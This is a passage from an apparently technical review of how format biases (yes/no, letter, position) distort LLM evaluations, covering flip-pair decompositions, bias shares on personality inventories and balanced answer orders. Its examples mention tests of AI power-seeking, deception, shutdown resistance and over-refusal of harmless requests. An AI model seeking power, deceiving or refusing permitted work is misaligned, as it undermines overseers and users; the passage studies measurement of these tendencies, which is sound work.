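| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

If the word "no" attracted these models, the last column would be higher than the one before it. It is much lower for four models and about equal for GPT-4o. So the comparison of "agree" with "disagree" suggests a pull towards "yes", if anything. The lower values could also come from a pull towards the first answer, because Braun's prompts always put "Yes" before "No", or the models may have trouble with the double negative.

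For all five models, every yes/no wording produced fewer positive classifications than the neutral wording did. The neutral wording may be partly responsible for this gap. With it, Llama-3.1-8B chose the named category 86% of the time, although only about half the texts in the two largest English tasks belonged to that category.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) provide better evidence for a pull towards "no" in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models the same factual questions in two forms, as yes/no questions and as choices between two options with equivalent content. They calculated how much more accurate each model was when the correct answer was negative than when it was positive. This gap was consistently larger in the yes/no form. It was largest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, which suggests that models default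 to "no" when they don't know the answer. Supplying relevant text or an "I don't know" option generally reduced the bias, but asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

Models can also be biased towards both negative judgements and the word "no". *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which models judged whether a text was positive or negative. In one condition "yes" meant positive, in another "no" meant positive, and in a third the answers were the letters K and L. The fitted biases were −0.89 towards negative judgements and −1.32 towards the word "No". Both 95% intervals excluded zero, but the one for negative judgements only narrowly.

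### The flip pair

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "Do you approve of taking over the budget? Answer only with yes or no." Answering "yes" means agreeing with the proposition in the question, using the word "yes", and choosing the first option listed. Any of these could make the model more likely to answer "yes", regardless of its preference about the budget. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, built a set of questions to measure these effects separately.

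Huang used 20 established moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. In each, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang calls these the cost–benefit course and the rule course. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning the request called for, making 1.35 million separate calls in total.

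The basic unit is a flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the response. Asking "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the cost–benefit course makes such a pair. Write p₊ for the probability that the model favours that course when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ for the probability when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The symmetric part, z, estimates the model's stance, and the antisymmetric part, b, estimates its pull towards "yes" or "no". This works because a real opinion affects both probabilities equally, while a pull towards either word raises one and lowers the other. Both z and b run from −1 to +1.

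A hypothetical model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 40% of the time and to "Do you oppose?" 10% of the time. Saying "no" to the second question favours the course, so p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.9. The stance is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.3, a moderate leaning towards the course, and the bias is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, a strong pull towards "no". An evaluator would report 40% support from the first question alone and 90% from the second alone.

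The answers have to be grouped by what they favour. The difference between the two "yes" rates, 40% and 10%, equals the stance, though it can be mistaken for a measure of inconsistency. The bias is how far the sum of the two rates is above or below 100%. For Braun's English totals for "agree" and "disagree", the formula gives a b between +0.20 and +0.30 for four models, towards "yes", and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

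### Separating the word from its position

A b of −0.5 could still come from the word "no" or from a preference for the last option, since most questions ask for "yes or no" in that order. Huang therefore crossed the two wordings with the two printed orders, which gives four versions of each question. Let d_yf be the bias with "yes" first and d_nf the bias with "no" first. Then

position = ½(d_yf − d_nf)

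word = ½(d_yf + d_nf)

The two terms add up to d_yf, the apparent bias that an ordinary yes/no test would measure. Positive values mean the model leans towards the first option and towards "yes".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off had the largest apparent bias, −0.91. Averaged over the approve and oppose questions, it said "yes" less than 5% of the time. The bias was the sum of a word term of −0.70, a pull toward "no", and a position term of −0.21, a pull toward the last option. Both terms favored "no" when "yes" was listed first, but they opposed each other when "no" was first, and the bias shrank to −0.48, or a "yes" rate of about 26%.

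These figures cover only 43% of the planned sets of four questions, because Huang's scoring program could not classify many of Sonnet 4.5's answers as yes or no. The figures include only sets in which the model gave a usable answer to all four versions, and it may behave differently on the rest.

### Verdict attachment

The four versions cannot separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, because a model that affirms always uses that word. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no in some versions, and the reverse in others. Combined with the approve/oppose wording and the printed order, this gives eight versions of each question. The table lists the answers of four imaginary models, three with a fixed habit and one that supports the cost–benefit course.

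| Question | A means | First option | Always A | Always first | Always affirms | Supports the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes | A | A | A | A | A |
| Approve? | yes | B | A | B | A | A |
| Approve? | no | B | A | B | B | B |
| Approve? | no | A | A | A | B | B |
| Oppose? | yes | A | A | A | A | B |
| Oppose? | yes | B | A | B | A | B |
| Oppose? | no | B | A | B | B | A |
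| Oppose? | no | A | A | A | B | A |

Any two of the imaginary models give the same answer in exactly four of the eight rows, so when an analyst measures one tendency by averaging over all the rows, the other three cancel. Huang calls the preference in the "always affirms" column verdict attachment, meaning the pull towards the affirmative or the negative verdict that remains once the design has balanced the answer word, the label and the position.

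The next table gives some of Huang's results. The verdict attachment and label preference columns come from the A/B versions, and the other columns from the yes/no versions. A negative label preference is a pull towards B.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
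| Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 almost never said "yes", but when the answers were letters it chose the affirmative one about half the time, so its bias was against the word rather than against affirming. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, had an apparent bias indistinguishable from zero in the yes/no versions, but with letters it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time. The 95% interval for its attachment to the affirmative answer was +0.27 to +0.58. The attachment also appeared when Huang replaced A and B with the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) or with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

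Huang argues that a yes/no test cannot expose Luna's attachment, because every yes/no question offers an affirmative verdict. But the word term does include any verdict attachment, since a model that always affirmed would say "yes" to both "approve" and "oppose" and have a word term of +1. Luna's word term is −0.03, perhaps because a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" cancels the attachment, or because the attachment arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into an arbitrary symbol.

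In a further experiment, Huang used two complete questions, each asking directly about one of the two courses, instead of changing one verb. Luna's verdict attachment with A and B then fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word term moved from −0.03 to −0.29. The gap between the two measures hardly changed, at 0.45 with the verb switch and 0.42 with the complete questions. A steady pull towards "no" would produce that result, but the results with other labels fit this explanation less well. Luna had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02), and it preferred "I do" to "I do not" (+0.29).

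Whichever explanation is right, +0.42 measures Luna under one wording of the question. The word terms of the two Claude models in this experiment also changed with the wording, from −0.70 to −0.85 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.40 to −0.58 for Haiku 4.5.

### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A model that is susceptible to bias can still have a small average bias. When it has a firm view on a dilemma, it will answer both questions in a flip pair according to that view, and b will be close to zero. To allow for this, Huang needed a measure of each model's stance that did not depend on yes/no questions.

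Each model rated how acceptable the two courses of action were, using 24 versions of the rating question that varied the numerical scale, its direction, the wording and which course was being rated. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the rule course, on a scale from −1 to +1. Here θ describes one model's stance on one dilemma, not a trait level that applies to a whole test. Estimates from different versions of the rating question typically differed by about 0.14, which is modest compared with biases of up to 0.9 in the binary questions.

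Huang then fitted this formula to each model's flip pairs:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

The susceptibility m is how far the wording moves the model's tipping point, in units of stance. The decisiveness parameter s sets how gradually the answers change from one course to the other, so a small s means an abrupt switch. In the two-parameter item response model, the slope is 1/s and the wording moves the difficulty b from −m to +m.

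A model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.2 has p₊ = 0.27 and p₋ = 0.73 on a dilemma where its stance is balanced, so its bias is −0.46. On a dilemma where its stance is +0.8, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, and the bias is only −0.04. Raising s to 1 reduces the bias on the balanced dilemma to −0.10, although the susceptibility has not changed.

The fit distinguished several cases among the configurations with little apparent bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to its tipping point on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word susceptibility, with an m of −0.03 and an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is good evidence that the effect is small, though the interval does not rule out a moderate one. Gemini 3 Flash was close to its tipping point on only three dilemmas, and the fit indicated a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning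 switched so abruptly that the dilemmas did not give a precise estimate of its susceptibility.

Huang also tested the formula on ten new dilemmas, predicting Haiku 4.5's average biases before decoding any of its binary answers. The predictions were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The formula is useful as a warning about tests made up of easy decisions, but these results give little support for using it to correct single items.

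### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases, but it did not affect every component equally. With a budget of 8,000 thinking tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias fell from −0.91 to −0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 but barely changed the word term, which went from −0.15 to −0.16. In Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 throughout, so measuring it alone would have missed the effect of reasoning.

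The models often did no reasoning even when it was requested. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A comparison of "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" therefore means little unless the evaluator also records how much the model reasoned.

### Decisions without an answer code

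Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words instead of choosing "yes", "no" or a letter. Two judge models from different families then classified each response as favouring the cost–benefit course, favouring the rule course, or not committing to either. Both judges found a decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response.

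The free-text decisions also agreed well with the ratings. Across dilemmas, the median correlation within a configuration was 0.87, and the correlation with z from the binary questions was equally high. This indicates that the models had fairly stable views underneath large response biases. But a constant shift does not change a correlation, so although the methods rank the dilemmas in much the same order, they could still disagree about where a model's opposition turns into support.

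The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas and excludes two about veterinary care, which some models refused to answer. With 1.35 million calls, each model's answers to those 18 are measured very precisely, but the sample is still only 18 dilemmas. Huang's simulations suggest that the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time on average. This shortfall matters a good deal for small effects but little for ones as large as Sonnet 4.5's word term. 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias after a correction for testing many components, counting only components larger than 0.05.

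The dilemmas are also well known, so they may have appeared in the models' training data, and no experiment here covers ordinary propensity items such as the one about the budget. The biases may also change over time. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 even though the model name stayed the same, while a measure of its yes/no bias remained at −0.27.

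### The effects that a response model must distinguish

These effects can push the same model in different directions, so "acquiescence" is too broad a name for them. With thinking off and letters for answers, Sonnet 5 leaned towards the affirmative verdict (+0.26) and towards the last option (−0.22). Of these effects, verdict attachment most resembles acquiescence in people, since it favours endorsing a claim regardless of its content. It differs from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a view the user has expressed, because Huang's prompts included no such view.

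A statistical model of responses needs separate terms for the verdict, the answer word, the position and the label. These terms must be estimated separately for each language model, because their signs and sizes vary too much for a common correction to work. But the analyst can estimate only the terms that the items make it possible to separate. If every item is answered "yes" or "no", the word and the verdict always coincide, so only the sum of their effects can be measured. If "yes" is also always the keyed answer, even that sum can't be separated from the propensity, just as a letter bias can't be when every keyed option is A.

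## How format habits pass for a trait or a shared goal

A model biased towards the letter A or the word "yes" will answer consistently, and evaluators usually treat consistency as a sign of a real propensity. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between 56 language models comes from such a bias.

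### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

The method depends on reverse-keyed items, where the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. In a questionnaire on neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees regardless of content agrees with both. A choice test can separate trait from bias in the same way by putting the power-seeking option under A in some items and under B in others.

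Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

answer = midpoint + keying × trait + bias + noise

or, for respondent i and item j,

x_ij = m + k_j t_i + b_i + e_ij

The midpoint of the answer scale is m, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait level t is the respondent's distance from the midpoint. The bias b, which here is unrelated to item difficulty, is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

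Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. A respondent's mean answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) are then

F = m + t + b

R = m − t + b

Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum, less the midpoint, gives the bias:

t = (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items of a five-point scale with its midpoint at 3. Its trait level is +0.4 and its bias is +0.8. An evaluator using only the forward items would place the model 1.2 points above the midpoint, while one using only the reverse items would, after reversing the scores, place it 0.4 below. In the power-seeking test, if A counts as 1 and B as 0, the midpoint is 0.5 and the always-A model averages 1 on both forward and reverse items. Its trait level is therefore zero and its bias is the largest possible.

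The same two means show what drives the differences across a whole group of respondents. Let V_t and V_b be the variances of the trait and the bias, and assume for now that the two are independent. Respondents with a high bias have high values of both F and R, which adds V_b to the covariance of the two means. Respondents with a high trait level have a high F and a low R, which subtracts V_t. So

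Cov(F, R) = V_b − V_t

Each mean has variance V_t + V_b, and dividing by that gives the correlation:

ρ = (V_b − V_t) / (V_b + V_t)

Write π for the bias share, V_b / (V_b + V_t). The first part of the fraction is then π and the second is 1 − π, so ρ = 2π − 1, and

π = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation ρ of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means trait and bias vary equally, and +1 means respondents differ only in bias. Remaining noise moves ρ towards zero and so moves both shares towards one half. If trait and bias are correlated, the covariance stays the same and its sign still reliably indicates which of them varies more, but the formula overstates the larger share.

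### What 56 models did on a personality inventory

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on five personality traits, to 46 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation. For comparison, the researchers used archived answers from 20,993 people. The table gives the correlation between the means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

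| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Models that agreed more with the forward items also agreed more with the reverse items, whereas people who agreed more with one set agreed less with the other, as they should if they were responding to the content. The bias share was 81–90% in the models and 9–16% in people.

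Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74, so the bias share stayed above three quarters. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, but leaving out items with a negation changed the correlations by less than 0.1.

Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between bias size and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open-weight models.

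A bias share depends on which respondents were tested. Half the models in the main comparison had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a panel of the strongest current models might have a lower share. Meyer and colleagues treat their results for proprietary models as descriptive because they tested only ten.

The direction of the bias also varied in the larger panel, with some models leaning towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the same for yes/no questions, with some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". By contrast, an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), found that every model it tested leaned towards agreement. After rescoring, the average gap between forward and reverse items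 was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A model that always agreed would have a gap of 4. Variation between models matters because a bias they all had to the same degree would move their scores together and create no differences between them.

The bias term includes anything that moves the forward and reverse answers in the same direction, not just the effects of format. A language model might sensibly deny both that it likes parties and that it prefers a quiet evening at home, since it does neither. The formula would count these answers as a bias towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the items presuppose a body or a will. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) deals with this by keeping unresolved items as "not applicable" and analysing them alongside the scored answers. But sensible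 denials can't explain why some models leaned towards agreement, and they are less of a worry in a test about decisions that an AI agent could face.

### Why a biased test looks reliable

Before interpreting a score, test developers usually check internal consistency, which is how strongly a test's items correlate with one another. They first rescore the reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more of the trait. In the formula above, rescoring multiplies each answer's distance from the midpoint by its keying, which leaves t + kb plus noise. The covariance between two items is then V_t + V_b if they have the same keying and V_t − V_b if they have opposite keying.

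If every item is forward-keyed, bias therefore raises internal consistency exactly as a real trait would, so a test can look highly reliable even when V_t is zero. Adding reverse-keyed items creates pairs of items for which bias lowers consistency, and in a balanced test the two effects nearly cancel. Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias point in opposite directions.

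They tested this prediction on 29 instruments, made up of five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Instruments with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items, and this relationship was stronger in the models (a correlation of −0.95) than in people (−0.41). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between the models' answers to different items was 0.61. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations fell to about zero and alpha became negative, reaching −0.52 on one behavioural task.

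The formula predicts a negative alpha when bias is strong and the trait hardly varies, so a negative value need not be an error. A balanced ten-item test has 25 pairs of items with opposite keying and 20 with the same keying, so the bias pulls the average correlation slightly below zero.

The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. They varied whether the model saw the preceding items, how they extracted its answer, and whether the answer scale ran forwards or backwards. Reversing the scale for every item does not help, because it flips the bias on forward and reverse items alike.

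The risk-taking measures included choices between lotteries, which resemble propensity items more closely than personality statements do. The riskier lottery was option B in some problems and option A in others. The tasks were no less prone to bias than the questionnaires. Averaged over the instruments that had both kinds of item, the models' bias was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30).

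The "decisions from description" task is weaker evidence than the other choice tasks because the risky option had one letter in gambles about gains and another in gambles about losses. A model that chose the safe option for gains and the risky one for losses, as people often do, would appear to prefer one letter.

### Two unrelated tests with one shared bias

Meyer and colleagues analysed one trait at a time, but their formula also shows what happens when an evaluator compares tests. The following calculation is an illustration and not one of their results. Take two tests, one of power-seeking and one of deception, and suppose that the two traits are unrelated and that each model has the same bias on both tests. Let p be the proportion of reverse-keyed items in each. After rescoring, the bias adds to the forward items and subtracts from the reverse ones, so a model's average scores are

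S₁ = t₁ + (1 − 2p) b

S₂ = t₂ + (1 − 2p) b

The traits contribute nothing to the covariance of the two scores, because they are unrelated. The bias contributes (1 − 2p)² V_b. Ignoring noise, and giving both tests the same bias share π, the correlation between the scores is

r = (1 − 2p)² π / [1 − π + (1 − 2p)² π]

| Reverse-keyed items | Bias share 0.85 | Bias share 0.50 | Bias share 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
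| None | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of correlations uses a bias share typical of the models in the study, and the last uses one typical of people. Psychologists can often rely on a few reverse-keyed items, but evaluators of language models need more. The eight-to-two split in the ten-item tests described earlier produces a correlation of 0.67 between two unrelated propensities.

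The keying can also produce a false trade-off. If every keyed option is labeled A in one test and B in the other, a bias share of 0.85 gives a correlation of −0.85 between the two tests' scores. An evaluator might conclude that power-seeking models tend to be honest.

Now suppose the evaluator has five such tests, say of power-seeking, deception, resistance to shutdown, flattery and risk-taking, none with reverse-keyed items. All ten correlations between the tests are 0.85. A factor analysis gives a single factor that fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) on every test, and accounts for 85% of the variance in the scores. This factor is the models' preference for a letter, but it could easily be mistaken for a single goal that drives all five behaviours.

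The usual checks would not reveal the mistake, because they test whether a factor is stable, and a response bias can be stable too. The factor would reappear if the evaluator split the models into two halves or tested new ones, and it would predict scores on a sixth test in the same format.

Without reverse-keyed items, the analysis also wouldn't show the tendency to agree as a separate factor. D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness Is Bliss*, simulated 14,400 sets of questionnaire answers from people with this tendency. When half the items were reverse-keyed and the tendency was strong, the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors nearly always indicated an extra one. When no items were reverse-keyed, they almost never did, because the trait factors accounted for the agreement.

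D'Urso and colleagues also found that ignoring agreement bias on such questionnaires caused only small errors in the correlation between traits, mostly below 0.1. This is less reassuring for language models, because items in the simulation's strongest condition had the same loading on agreement as on the trait, whereas in the models that Meyer and colleagues tested, the bias had at least four times the variance of the trait.

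Real data show signs of the same effect. In *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, a questionnaire study of people, the positively keyed items correlated .64 with a measure of conspiracist thinking and the negatively keyed items only .22. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that language models answering workplace surveys as assigned personas tended to answer in the same direction on two scales meant to measure different aspects of job performance, which inflated the correlation between the scales. Part of this came from reusing the same number for similar wording, and part came from treating a "hardworking" persona as good at everything, which is a response to content and not a format habit.

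The same question arises with safety benchmarks that have no letter labels. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes a factor analysis of refusals on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. The first eigenvalue, which measures the variation captured by the leading factor, was about seven times the second. The paper concludes that models refuse very different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. But refusing is the safe answer to every request in the set, so a model that recognises harm and a model that refuses indiscriminately both score high. The paper also cites research on models' internal workings that found a single direction governs refusal. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism, but it doesn't establish what triggers it.

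In tests of refusal, harmless requests that look harmful act as reverse-keyed items. The benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed include one made up of such requests and two that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Scores on the two harmful-request benchmarks correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on the harmless-request benchmark, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Putting +0.67 to +0.77 into the formula for the bias share gives roughly 85%, about the same as on the personality inventory, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks are not matched versions of the same items. The result suggests that the models differed more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

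### When the bias changes from test to test

In the illustration, a model had exactly the same bias on both tests. If the two biases instead correlate at only r_b, the correlation between the scores is multiplied by r_b. With an r_b of 0.6, a bias share of 0.85 and no reverse-keyed items, the correlation between the scores falls from 0.85 to 0.51. With a quarter of the items reverse-keyed, it falls from 0.59 to 0.35.

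Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within one inventory and within one type of instrument, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Huang likewise found that GPT-5.6-Luna's bias depended on whether it answered in words or letters. Even in people, the evidence for a stable bias is mixed. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, cite several studies that found the tendency to agree fairly stable across topics and over years, and others that found little consistency.

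A false shared factor is most likely among tests with the same format, which evaluators tend to produce in bulk from a single template. A suite that mixes formats could instead yield several false factors. If half the tests are agree/disagree questionnaires and half are choices between A and B, the analysis might find one factor for each half, and an evaluator could easily mislabel them "stated values" and "behaviour".

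The zero in the last row of the table also depends on the bias acting equally on forward and reverse items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this improbable for personality questionnaires, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. If the bias is 80% as strong on the reverse items, two balanced tests with a bias share of 0.85 still correlate at 0.05. If it is half as strong, they correlate at 0.26. Balancing the keying, which the next section explains, removes most of the problem, but whether it removes all of it depends on how the items are worded.

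Unmodelled bias can also cause the opposite error and split one trait in two. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* examined a four-item questionnaire on how far people feel in control of their lives, using a sample of the German population. The items measured a single trait, but only after the analysis accounted for agreement bias. Balanced keying does not prevent this error, because it keeps the bias out of a test's total score but not out of the answers to individual items.

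### What a high bias share leaves open

A bias share of 85% means that bias accounts for 85% of the variance between models, not 85% of any one model's answer. A propensity that all models have to the same degree adds nothing to that variance. Suppose the models in a panel all have trait levels close to +1.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while their biases have a standard deviation of 0.5. The bias share is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 96%, but every model still has a strong propensity, which appears in the mean of the trait estimates.

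This is the main gap between the study's findings and its title. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model seeks power needs its level on the trait, which a variance share doesn't measure. Developers train their models towards similar standards of conduct, so shared propensities are quite likely. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports one such pattern, in which the models generally gave more prosocial and self-controlled answers and were less likely to endorse dominance or harmful intent. In Stanford HAI's interview on models' tendency to give socially desirable answers, *large language models just want be liked*, the researcher Salecha says that reverse-coding the questions was the only remedy that reduced the tendency, and that it didn't work very well. Reverse coding should largely cancel a bias towards one end of the scale,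 so this tendency seems to depend on the questions' content.

The personality inventory itself shows less sign of a strong shared propensity. Once Meyer and colleagues separated out the bias, the models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. But the inventory's items are about things like parties and worrying, and items about power-seeking could give different results.

The formula also leaves out preferences specific to an item. A model might readily take over a budget but refuse to switch off an activity log, and the formula would include that difference in the noise term. Meyer and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which largely removes randomness from the output, so much of the noise term must be reactions to particular items.

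Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured such reactions directly in *Machine individuality*. They asked ten open-weight models to rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as morality, emotional tone and concreteness, with five repetitions. They then divided the variation in the ratings into four parts. On average, 32.1% came from agreement between the models about the words, and 16.9% came from a model's own judgement of particular words. This second share ranged from 4.8% for emotional tone to 34.0% for the association of words with gender. The rest of the variation came from each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and from noise.

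A model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other qualities than from other models' deviations. So language models do differ in ways that depend on content, even though the personality inventory mostly measured bias. But the judgement test had no reversed scales, so a model that really does judge everything more harshly would count as biased.

Meyer and colleagues list further limits. They treated each model as a single respondent in its default state and did not test personas. They tested only models already trained as assistants, and the instruments covered only personality and risk. The formula has no terms for item difficulty or for a preference for the middle or the ends of the scale, and 56 respondents is a small sample for studying individual differences. They could not say what causes the bias. They leave open whether the problem is that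 the questionnaires were written for people or that the models have no stable dispositions to measure, and they warn against assuming the second.

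## Arranging items and answer orders so that format can be separated from content

An evaluator can separate a model's preference from a format bias only if the two favour different answers on some items. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the keyed option are θ + λ when that option is labelled A and θ − λ when it is labelled B, where θ is the model's preference for the content and λ is its bias towards the label A. The table gives the results for three invented models.

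| Model | θ | λ | Picks keyed option when it is A | Picks keyed option when it is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks power, no letter bias | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Indifferent, drawn to A | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Avoids power, strongly drawn to A | −1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |

If the keyed option is always A, the evaluator sees only the first column of percentages, in which the three models are identical. More items, calls or models would not help, because every answer depends on the same sum, θ + λ. Software may still print separate estimates of θ and λ if the analyst adds an assumption, such as a penalty on large values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *OSCAR*, a study of language models that judge which of two texts is better, that in such cases the penalty, rather than the data, determines which explanation is favoured.

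Before making any calls, an evaluator can check whether a design can separate the effects by building a table with one row per planned call and one column per effect. Each cell is +1 if the effect favours the keyed option and −1 if it works against it. If two columns are identical, or one is a linear combination of others, no analysis can separate those effects. For example, when the keyed option is always A, the trait and label columns are identical because both contain only +1.

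### Choosing the orders

Every option has to make sense in any position, which rules out "none of the above" and options that refer to another by its letter. The keyed option should also match the others in length and tone. If it is longer, it stays longer in every position, so reordering cannot cancel a preference for longer answers.

With four options, the four rotations are the smallest set of orders that puts each option in each position equally often, but they do not balance which option follows which. In the rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, option 2 comes directly after option 1 three times, and option 1 never comes directly after option 2. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, found that neighbours affected the choices of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. When they separated the right answer from the most similar wrong option, the selection rate of that wrong option (apparently its share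 of the errors) fell from 42% to 33%, though accuracy hardly changed.

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured how much order sensitivity remains after averaging over rotations. They gave 1,200 questions to two small Qwen3 models, using the four rotations of the original answer order and the four rotations of the reversed order. Averaging the probabilities within each set cancels a fixed position preference. Even so, the two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Single orders from the two sets disagreed on 42% and 28% of questions, so averaging removed about half of the disagreement.

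Another set of four orders also balances which option directly follows which: 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each option still appears once in each position, and it comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Only the full set of 24 orders balances all the longer patterns.

Random orders are a reasonable substitute for balanced ones if the evaluator only wants an average. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six models graded texts by choosing from a list of score descriptions, which was shown in different orders. Averages over ten balanced orders agreed with human ratings about as well as averages over ten random ones. For the models that benefited from reordering, about two-thirds of the improvement came within the first three orders. But with only four random orders per item, an option will often appear in the same position twice,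 which makes position bias harder to measure.

Balancing across items takes even fewer model calls, but it gives less information. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, one per cultural region, and spread every region's answers over all ten positions. The number of valid answers implies about one call per model per dilemma. This layout stops a position preference from favouring one region overall, but it doesn't reveal which answers would have changed in another order. The models still chose the first option disproportionately often, as expected, because balancing the positions doesn't weaken a model's preference for one of them.

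### Moving the letters

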